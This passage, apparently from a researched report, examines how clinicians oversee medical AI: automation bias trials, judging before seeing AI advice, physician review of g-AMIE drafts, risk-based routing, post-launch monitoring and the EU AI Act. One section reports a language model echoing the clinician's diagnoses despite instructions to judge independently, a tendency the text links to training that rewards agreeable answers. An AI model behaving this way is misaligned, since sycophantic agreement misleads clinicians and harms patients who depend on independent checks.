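Doctors scored clearly higher with the AI than with ordinary resources, whether they judged before or after seeing its answer, but neither group outscored the AI. The AI-first group scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the clinician-first group (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16, p = 0.026). This was one of several secondary outcomes, and Everett and colleagues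 call their study exploratory, so another trial should confirm the result before anyone relies on it. The trial did not show that judging first leads to better answers.

It was also a poor test of whether judging first keeps doctors from anchoring on wrong advice. The software scored higher than the unaided doctors on average, and Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in its advice. Doctors who anchor on a source better than themselves will usually gain. Hospitals worry about what happens when the source is wrong, and only the clinician-first group's results include any figures on that. After those doctors saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total). The AI-first doctors never answered unaided, so there is no way to tell how often they would have given a better answer without the software.

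#### Time and goodwill

Cases took 631 seconds on average in the AI-first group and 688 in the clinician-first group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Six doctors in the clinician-first group didn't follow the instructions in every case, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Excluding these six doctors, the gap grew to 92 seconds (p = 0.016). If Ruth's officer spent an extra 92 seconds on each of his thirty waiting patients, he would finish 46 minutes later. His cases would probably take less writing than an exam question, but he also has far less time.

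Clinicians did not appear to like the tool less when they made a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. In that group, 98% enjoyed working with the tool, compared with 96% in the other group, and 95% would use it daily. However, the participants were paid volunteers in a one-hour session, and people who sign up for an AI study probably already like AI. They had also chosen to spend the hour reasoning carefully, unlike a doctor at the end of a night shift.

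#### When the AI copies the clinician

The trial showed that in a clinician-first design, the doctor's answers can influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues had instructed the software to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it had already been given them. In a sample of 29 clinician-first cases, the software's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it analysed the same cases without the doctor's answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% with the doctor's answers and 24% without them.

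The sample covers only two of the six cases, but the gap is large and fits the known tendency of language models to agree with their users. Everett and colleagues link this tendency to training that rewards answers people like. In the calculation above, the AI could correct 180 of the clinician's errors in 1,000 cases. If it repeated her wrong answer in half of those, she would see only 90 corrections and would take its agreement in the other 90 as confirmation.

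Designers can avoid this by having the software analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer, and by hiding the result until she has recorded hers. Telling the software to ignore her answer evidently isn't enough. The same problem arises whenever the software reads a record that already contains the clinician's diagnosis, as AI Consult does in Kenya. AI Consult has to read the clinician's plan because it is designed to criticise that plan rather than give an independent opinion, but this makes a lack of criticism weaker evidence that the plan is sound.

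### Forced thinking before 2026

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) made cognitive forcing popular in AI research, though its experiment was not a clinical trial. It compared three forcing designs with two simple forms of explained AI advice and with no AI, in 199 participants. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the explanations. On average, they gave the most help to people high in "need for cognition", meaning those who like effortful thinking. People who dislike it benefited less, although hospitals may most want to reach them.

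According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones participants found frustrating or cumbersome. This matters in a clinic because staff can easily get around such a design. For example, an officer who must record a diagnosis before continuing can just type a symptom such as "breathless".

Later results were less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), requiring people to write their own response before seeing the AI's did not offset the harm done by its fabrications. They found the extra step too effortful, and participants relied on the AI more when the step wasn't required. The study suggests requiring it only where the AI isn't highly confident. This would save effort but miss the AI's confident errors, which are probably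 the hardest to catch.

Results were also poor in a setting closer to care. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed especially among people low in need for cognition, which matches the pattern in Buçinca and colleagues.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

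The most worrying result for the clinician-first order comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. Neely (2026) reports its main figures in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 6 of the 48 (12.5%) said without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly.

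Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve performance. In the last block, the group that did this scored 52%, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

If a reliability of 0% means that every AI answer was wrong, then every correct answer in that block was an override, and the physicians overrode the AI in more than half of the cases. Yet most of them didn't report that it had deteriorated. Perhaps they blamed each disagreement on a difficult recording. A clinician can reject wrong advice one case at a time without realising that the tool has failed, so a hospital that relies on staff complaints may be slow to find out.

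The 13-point gap between the groups is harder to interpret. Neely reports no confidence interval for it, and with 48 physicians divided between groups, a difference of this size in a single block could be chance. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in that block. If a physician based her first answer on misleading cues, committing to it early would have made the error harder to correct. This is a guess, but it would explain why a method meant to protect good judgement did nothing here, where physicians couldn't rely on what they heard and saw.

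Neely adds that the task tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. The researchers call the study initial evidence. The study is enough to reject the claim that judging first reliably protects clinicians, but not to show that judging first makes them perform worse.

### When the evidence contradicts the label

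A clinician might still correct a misleading AI by seeing what happens to her patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 physicians in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

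The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. After the last patient, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right rating is the difference between the recovery rates:

effectiveness = (% who recover with the drug) − (% who recover without it).

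| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that works: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Drug that works: mean rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: mean rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians who followed the labels in the first experiment would have harmed patients. They treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive, and because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five fewer patients would have recovered.

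The useless drug shows why feedback failed. An average physician gave it to about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 11 of the others. At a recovery rate of 70%, she would see about 16 treated patients recover in the first group and 8 in the second, so the label would appear to be right. To find out that the drug does nothing, she would have to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but by following the AI she had left only six or seven patients untreated in the highly sensitive group, which reduced the evidence that could have contradicted it.

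Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying this to real care. The physicians were recruited through an online survey platform. They had no history, examination or test result, and no reason to think that the AI was experimental. They reasonably followed the label for the first few patients, but failed to abandon it after 60. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability did not detectably affect how often they gave the drug, so general warnings to be sceptical may have little effect.

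Every physician saw the label before judging, so the study can't show whether judging first would have helped. It probably wouldn't have here, because the physicians had no other information to tell the patients apart.

### Why the results differ

Judging first can help only clinicians with enough skill to judge the case themselves. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the clearest figures on skill come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Both groups did about equally well without a wrong suggestion, so the experienced readers' advantage appeared mainly when the AI was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*,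 from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, likewise reports that medical students deferred more to incorrect AI advice than experienced primary care doctors did.

Even skilled clinicians who judge first sometimes give up a correct answer after seeing the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied computational pathology, where software helps to read tissue images. It found that AI improved performance overall, but wrong AI advice led participants to reverse a correct independent assessment in 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make their effects worse. More experienced and self-assured participants depended less on the AI. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and some of them gave up correct answers too.

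Asking people to think harder also does little if the fact that would change their minds isn't in front of them. When the AI claimed that a patient in the Everett trial had a fever, one doctor noticed that the recorded temperature was too low and said so. She could check the claim against a number on the page. The physicians listening to heart sounds had no such number, and those in Vinas and colleagues had to compare groups from memory.

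In a recent trial, researchers tried to point clinicians to the doubtful cases instead. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports that 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers computed these ratings from the judgements of three other language models. The group that saw them scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

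This trial is the best recent evidence that a design can reduce the harm from planted errors, and its design doesn't require the clinician to answer first. But physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which of them worked. The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the mistake. If they all make the same mistake, the clinician sees a green light and has one more reason to accept the wrong answer.

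Software can also withhold its doubtful predictions, which leaves the clinician to judge those cases alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared this approach with no AI and with AI that showed every prediction, in a study of 259 clinicians. Withholding reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses an illness. One possible explanation is that clinicians read the missing prediction as reassurance.

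#### Training

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to require, but there is little evidence for it. All 72 physicians in the traffic-light trial had already been trained in AI, and the cues still improved their scores, so the training had left room for improvement. Because there was no untrained group, the trial can't show how much the training helped. Everett and colleagues reminded doctors that the software could make mistakes, but their performance still worsened on 12 cases after they consulted it.

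People's first experience with a tool may matter more than what an instructor tells them about it. Dratsch and colleagues made all of the AI's first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. A hospital builds credibility in much the same way when it introduces software by demonstrating its successes. Better training would mix known errors into practice cases, ask clinicians to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and then show them which errors they had accepted. Neely proposes planting known errors in reviewers' ordinary work to measure how many they catch, and the results could also serve as feedback. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study were told whether patients recovered, but not whether the AI's label had been right.

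This evidence doesn't justify making clinicians write a full answer for every patient, because the extra work is certain and the benefit has so far been uneven. A short first answer makes most sense where the clinician has the skill and information to reach one, where a wrong diagnosis would do serious harm, and where the software produces its answer without access to the clinician's. Ruth's officer could type "heart or kidneys?" in a few seconds. If the software then suggested only heart failure, he would have a reason to test her urine before signing.

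## How oversight is divided between people and AI

A clinician who writes a quick answer before reading the AI's protects one decision about one patient. A service that sees hundreds of patients a day also has to decide which parts of the AI's work a person reviews, and when. A clinician might review and approve everything the AI prepares, or see only the cases that look risky or uncertain. Staff might also monitor how the whole system performs after launch. Many services combine these arrangements.

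| Arrangement | What the AI does | What reaches a person | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Prepares a plan or message for every patient | Every case, before the patient receives anything | The reviewer lacks the time or the facts to find the errors |
| Routing | Scores every case and decides which ones get a full check | Cases that look risky or uncertain | Nobody looks closely at cases where the AI is confident and wrong |
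| Monitoring | Carries on as usual | Error rates, sampled cases and alarms | Nobody has the job, or the figures arrive too late |

### Approving what the AI has prepared

Under asynchronous oversight, a clinician reviews a case after the AI has finished its part and before anyone makes a decision for the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text.

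g-AMIE starts by taking the patient's history. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks more questions to tell them apart, and then it summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. It must not tell the patient what she probably has or what she should do about it. A separate program checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply if necessary, up to three times. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

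After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note in a standard medical format, with the patient's account, any measurements, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message giving the patient the diagnosis and next steps. A doctor reviews the note and message beside the full transcript and can edit both. The doctor then authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no individual advice until the doctor has decided, which makes this arrangement A2 on Liu's scale.

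#### Sixty scenarios with actors

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE as the interviewer, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold individual advice and write a note and a message. Experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel of doctors rated the results.

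| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct (scored by software) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Scenarios where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

g-AMIE did well, but the comparison flatters it. Doctors normally discuss diagnoses during a consultation, and these ones had no training in holding back or in consulting by text. Vedadi and colleagues say that their study probably underestimates clinicians. Nearly all of the researchers also work for Google, which makes the system.

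Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. But reviewers declined to send the message in 4 of the 60 scenarios, and those patients would need a follow-up. If each follow-up takes as long as a full consultation, the doctor spends on average 0.60 + 4/60 ≈ 0.67 of the time of a full consultation on each patient, which reduces the saving to about a third.

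#### What the edits achieved

Across all three groups, reviewers thought that about 40% of the sections needed edits that probably mattered clinically. But the panel judged that their edits to g-AMIE's work improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios, made them worse in 13 (21.7%), and made no difference in the other 43.

The same reviewers helped more when the drafts were weaker. They improved the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career doctors' scenarios and in 10 of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The accuracy formula given earlier predicts this pattern, because a better draft has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that a reviewer could mistakenly change.

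Some of the apparent damage may be harmless. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for its list of diagnoses. The panel may have marked the shorter notes down even though the patient would have received the same care. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that doctors' usual standards for judging notes don't work as well for AI-written ones.

Averages can also hide the few cases where review matters most. g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details at a rate of 12.5%, no worse than the rates for the human groups. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected such errors, which they could do by comparing the note with the transcript.

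A physician who reads a transcript can't learn from it what the patient would have said to questions nobody asked. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% in the human groups. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them, but some omissions will matter. If software interviewed Ruth this way, a hospital physician reading the transcript would learn about the missing toilet near her stall only if the software had asked about her working day. In later interviews, the reviewers said they had too few ways to contact patients or escalate their care.

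A doctor who has to approve a draft can therefore catch statements that contradict the record, but a service can't assume that the doctor will make a good draft better. The panel rated the reviewer's decision as appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's scenarios, usually because it thought the notes still needed different edits. The study also didn't test whether doctors read AI drafts less carefully after seeing hundreds of good ones, which may be the greatest danger in practice. Its reviewers hadn't seen that many and didn't know which drafts came from an AI. Vedadi and colleagues say that the system still needs testing in real-world settings.

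### When approval becomes a formality

Some services have a doctor supervise the conversation while it happens. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over. Vedadi and colleagues argue that asynchronous review removes the bottleneck this creates. A doctor no longer has to be free while the patient is typing, but someone still has to find time for the review later. If 40 cases arrive each day and the doctor can review 30, then 50 patients are waiting by the end of a five-day week.

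The temptation is to clear the queue by reading faster. The time for each case is simply

minutes per case = minutes available for review / number of cases.

The table applies this to a doctor who has two hours a day for review. The last column is an estimate.

| Cases a day | Time per case | What she can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 minutes | Read the transcript and the note, and look up anything doubtful |
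| 30 | 4 minutes | Read the note and check a few points in the transcript |
| 60 | 2 minutes | Read the note |
| 240 | 30 seconds | Read the diagnosis and sign |

Approval becomes a formality once she no longer has time to compare the AI's draft with anything outside it. In this example, with a system like g-AMIE, that happens somewhere between 30 and 60 cases. At 60, she could still notice a note that contradicts itself, but the note about the abdominal pain was consistent, so she would have had to open the transcript to find the mistake.

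She might instead check some cases properly and sign the rest unread. In that case,

share of errors caught = share of cases checked × chance that a proper check finds an error.

If a doctor has two hours a day to review the AI's cases, and a proper check takes six minutes and finds 60% of errors, she can check 20 cases a day. With 20 cases in the queue, she catches 60% of the AI's errors. With 60 cases and no way to tell which need attention, she catches 20%, and with 120 she catches 10%. In each situation, the log records that a doctor approved every case.

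This limits how far approval can relieve a shortage of staff. g-AMIE's reviewers needed about 60% of the time of a full consultation, so each doctor could serve at most two-thirds more patients. To triple the number of patients per doctor, a service would have to cut review to a third of the time of a consultation, just over half what those reviewers took. The study doesn't show how effective review would be at that speed.

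#### Sign-off at an insurer

Insurance provides a documented example of very fast sign-off. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a computer program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At the reported rate, the denials would have taken about 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 at one minute each. The program matched treatments against lists of diagnoses, which is much simpler than current AI, but the time needed to sign off at either speed doesn't depend on the software.

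In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes a similar process with newer tools. A large health plan's system may produce thousands of recommendations a day on claims and eligibility. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, look over the others for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a time for each. Knight writes for CureIS Healthcare, a vendor in this market, and doesn't name an insurer, so her account illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. She adds that many plans can prove somebody looked at a decision, but few can reconstruct the data, rules and recommendation the reviewer was shown, a concern that applies to hospitals too.

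Clinicians usually handle fewer cases than insurers, but they review them between other duties. An article in BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs. It objects that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention must then supervise software as well as care for patients. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Nicholson Price raises the same problem and thinks it is worst where money is short. In the near term, he wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited oversight tasks, with training and support.

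His advice fits the arithmetic. Following the instruction "check this plan" can take any amount of time, whereas confirming that the kidney test is less than a year old and that the patient isn't vomiting takes a minute and can fail visibly. But a short list protects patients only from the errors its writers expected.

Quick approval is sometimes reasonable. If the AI drafts appointment reminders and rarely makes a mistake, reading each one closely would waste time that sicker patients need. The service would do better to say openly that the AI sends the reminders and staff check a sample, because signing each one would imply a check that nobody made.

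### Sending only some cases to a person

A doctor who has 60 cases and time to review 20 would catch far more errors if she knew which 20 to open. Routing, which researchers also call deferral, is meant to select those cases. The software scores each case for risk or uncertainty and sends those above a threshold to one or more people.

Where to put the threshold depends on how likely mistakes are and how much they matter. Let e be the AI's chance of being wrong about a case and h the clinician's. Let L be the harm from a wrong answer and c the cost of the clinician's time, measured on the same scale. Sending the case to her is worthwhile if

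e × L > h × L + c, which means e > h + c / L.

For example, she might be wrong in 5% of such cases and need ten minutes for each, and the service might spend up to 200 minutes of her time to prevent one error. Then c / L is 10/200, or 5%, and a case should go to her when the AI's chance of error is above 10%. If preventing an error is worth 1,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 6%.

The rule compares the AI with the clinician on the same case, and a case that is hard for the AI may also be hard for her. If h is also high, sending her the case achieves little. CoDoC, a deferral method that Google researchers published in 2023, accounted for this by learning from past cases at which levels of AI confidence clinicians had been more accurate than the AI, and deferring to them only at those levels. The researchers tested it on historical records, so it didn't affect any patient's care.

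Some services already pass questions to people when the AI is uncertain. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India over WhatsApp. When it can't answer, the question goes to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Their replies improve the material ASHABot draws on for later questions. This uses the nurse-midwives' time well if the software correctly identifies the questions it can't answer.

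#### Errors that stay below the threshold

A made-up clinic shows what happens to the other patients. Its software scores 1,000 people, of whom 50 are seriously ill.

| Risk score | Patients | Seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 600 | 3 |
| 2% to 10% | 250 | 12 |
| Above 10% | 150 | 35 |

If a clinician sees everyone with a score of 2% or more, she sees 400 people, including 47 of the 50 who are seriously ill. If the threshold is 10%, she sees only 150 people but misses 15 of the 50. At five minutes per person, she spends about 21 more hours with the lower threshold and finds 12 more seriously ill patients.

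Even at the lower threshold, the software classifies three ill people as safe, and no clinician will look at them. Routing misses errors that the software doesn't flag, while an on-request tool misses those the clinician doesn't suspect. On a crisis line, someone who calmly writes that he has put his affairs in order may get a low distress score and stay with the AI when he most needs a person.

Overconfident software makes this worse. In the threshold example, a case with a true 15% chance of error should go to the clinician. If the software estimates the chance at 4%, it keeps the case, and the clinician can't correct the estimate because she never sees the case.

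#### Breast screening in Sweden

Routing has at least been tested in a large randomised trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

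Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between a negative screening and the next appointment. The counts below come from The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

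| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, and interim results had already shown a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. Double reading takes two readings per mammogram, so a 44% reduction leaves an average of about 1.12. If every mammogram had at least one reader, at most about 12% were routed to a second.

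The Telegraph India reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the confidence interval in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not worse than double reading by more than a margin the researchers set in advance, but it doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

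The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, or 65 more in total, although random assignment should have made the groups alike. Ordinary screening would probably have found some of these extra cancers at the next round, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The counts don't show how many cancers were of each kind. Harmless tumours also raise the share of cancers found at screening as much as dangerous ones do. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics, according to the Lancet abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer.

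The MASAI trial supports using AI scores to choose which mammograms get a second reader. A radiologist still reads every mammogram, so someone could notice a cancer in one with a low score. The trial is not evidence for letting AI clear low-risk cases alone, as happened with the 600 patients in the hypothetical clinic.

It may not transfer easily to other places either. Kalyan Sivasailam, founder of an Indian radiology AI company, told the news agency PTI that Sweden has standardised equipment, experienced radiologists and an organised programme, while image quality in India varies enormously between a hospital in Mumbai and one in rural Bihar. England is now running its own trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

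### Watching the system after launch

The three ill patients with low scores can only come to light if somebody looks at cases that the software considers safe. The clinic could call back a random 5% of its low-risk patients, or 30 of the 600. The chance that this includes at least one of the three is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

After ten such groups, the clinic has called back 300 people and has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% chance of having found at least one missed patient. Small samples will therefore eventually show that the software misses people, but the clinic will find it harder to notice if the software starts to miss more of them. In 300 calls, it would expect to find 1.5 missed patients at the usual rate and 3 if the rate had doubled, but it would find 3 or more about one time in five even if the rate had not changed.

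The rate can change even when nobody changes the software. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists new coding practices, laboratory equipment and patient populations among the causes. Models built before the COVID-19 pandemic behaved unpredictably once it began. Hospitals can't rely on staff to notice the change, as the physicians listening to heart sounds showed.

#### How much monitoring there is

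*From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that funding for this is rare. According to a survey described in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), about a quarter of US hospitals used FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, but few of them piloted and monitored the tools comprehensively. Hospitals' use of AI has changed a great deal since then.

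*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

The finding doesn't support Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". He names neither the review nor its authors, so readers can't check how it chose the 12 studies or what it counted as formal. A study may also leave out monitoring that the hospital does, particularly if the researchers wrote it up soon after launch. The sample is also small. Even if one deployment in five had such oversight, a random sample of 12 would contain none about 7% of the time.

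Some services do monitor their AI. Penda counted the alerts left in red. Mount Sinai in New York has a team that tests higher-risk tools before deployment and follows them afterwards, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. Yesil's finding is a good reason to ask what a hospital does after launch, but not to assume that it does nothing.

#### The work that monitoring takes

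Hospitals that want to monitor their AI face the same shortage of time as the doctor with 60 cases. TechTarget reports that Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. At that rate, it would have over 210 within a year. If a basic assessment took 40 hours of staff time, the new features alone would need 480 hours a month, or about three full-time employees, without rechecking the old ones. Inova used to track its AI with documents and spreadsheets, but its chief data and AI officer, Jon McManus, says the amount of AI began to outpace the staff's ability "to deal with it by hand".

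Inova and Mount Sinai now use a commercial platform to keep inventories and track performance. Mount Sinai is still testing whether this reduces the work of assessment, and its chief digital transformation officer says that it can't yet automate the full process. Software can count disagreements and draw graphs, but a hospital that automates its monitoring also needs someone to check the monitoring software.

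Hospitals can easily measure how often clinicians and the AI disagree, because the count takes only days and doesn't depend on learning which patients were ill. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an English hospital trust studied disagreements while it introduced software for detecting fractures. The trust used the results, along with other lessons from its AI projects, to create a pre-deployment checklist, so problems with one tool could help staff prepare for the next. Counting disagreements won't reveal mistakes that the clinician and the AI share, and if clinicians defer to the AI more over time, the count will fall whether or not the software improves. A hospital therefore also needs some cases where the clinician answered before seeing the AI's answer, and some data on patient outcomes.

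#### Who can stop it

Someone must also be able to act on the results. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek report from 2026, describes AEGIS, a framework from Sweden's Karolinska Institute that separates two decisions a hospital or manufacturer could easily confuse. The first is whether to release an updated model, which can be approved, conditionally approved, referred for clinical review, or rejected. The second is whether the model already in use needs closer attention, for which AEGIS has a separate alarm. Separating them is sensible because rejecting a bad update doesn't fix an old version that has stopped working well.

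An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone with the power to respond. Agyei (2026) finds in *Beyond the algorithm* that it is not always clear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI, and that this work is not always done consistently. The maker may expect the hospital to report problems while the hospital expects the maker to find them. Liu proposes controls that withhold or suspend an AI's actions, or reduce its autonomy, when the conditions that justified them no longer hold.

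In Ruth's district, that could mean naming one physician who reads the monthly figures and is allowed to turn off the drafted prescriptions the same day. The software would go back to offering advice, and the clinical officers would have to write every prescription themselves. The physician would need to know beforehand that the clinics could cope with thirty people waiting, or she might hesitate to turn the drafts off.

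## Who holds legal authority, who bears the blame and what patients may refuse

The district physician who can turn off Ruth's drafted prescriptions got that power from her employer. The law can also give people power over clinical AI, or reserve some decisions for them. European and American rules mostly concern what a clinician must be able to check and override, and they give patients much less power.

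### What the EU asks of makers and hospitals

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect most clinical AI to count as high-risk, including software that reads scans or supports diagnosis.

Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the overseers must be able to do. The right-hand column treats Ruth's clinic as if it were in the EU.

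| What overseers must be able to do | What that could mean in Ruth's clinic |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The officer knows that the software does worse without a recent kidney test |
| Stay aware of automation bias | He knows that he may accept "heart failure" because it is on the screen |
| Interpret the output correctly | He knows what "80%" refers to |
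| Disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation | He can prescribe something else, or nothing |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Somebody can turn it off, and the clinic can cope without it |

Makers only have to enable these things as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The duty on automation bias is probably the easiest to meet without changing anything, because a warning in the manual might be enough. Warnings didn't seem to help much in the experiment with the useless drug. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on makers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The software's maker has no control over parts of that context, such as the thirty people waiting outside the officer's door.

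Hospitals have more control. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend it and alert the maker and the authorities.

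"Authority" and "support" are the important words in Article 26 because they come close to describing what a doctor needs in practice to have decision authority. A regulator could reasonably say that a doctor with 30 seconds per case lacks the necessary support. But the article sets no minimum time and lets hospitals organise their own resources, so a hospital could also argue that a trained doctor with an override button is enough.

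#### When the duties start

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which of the Act's duties it will limit where product law already gives equal protection |
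| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

Software that diagnoses heart failure would normally count as a medical device, so its date would be August 2028. Hospitals seem to need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act.

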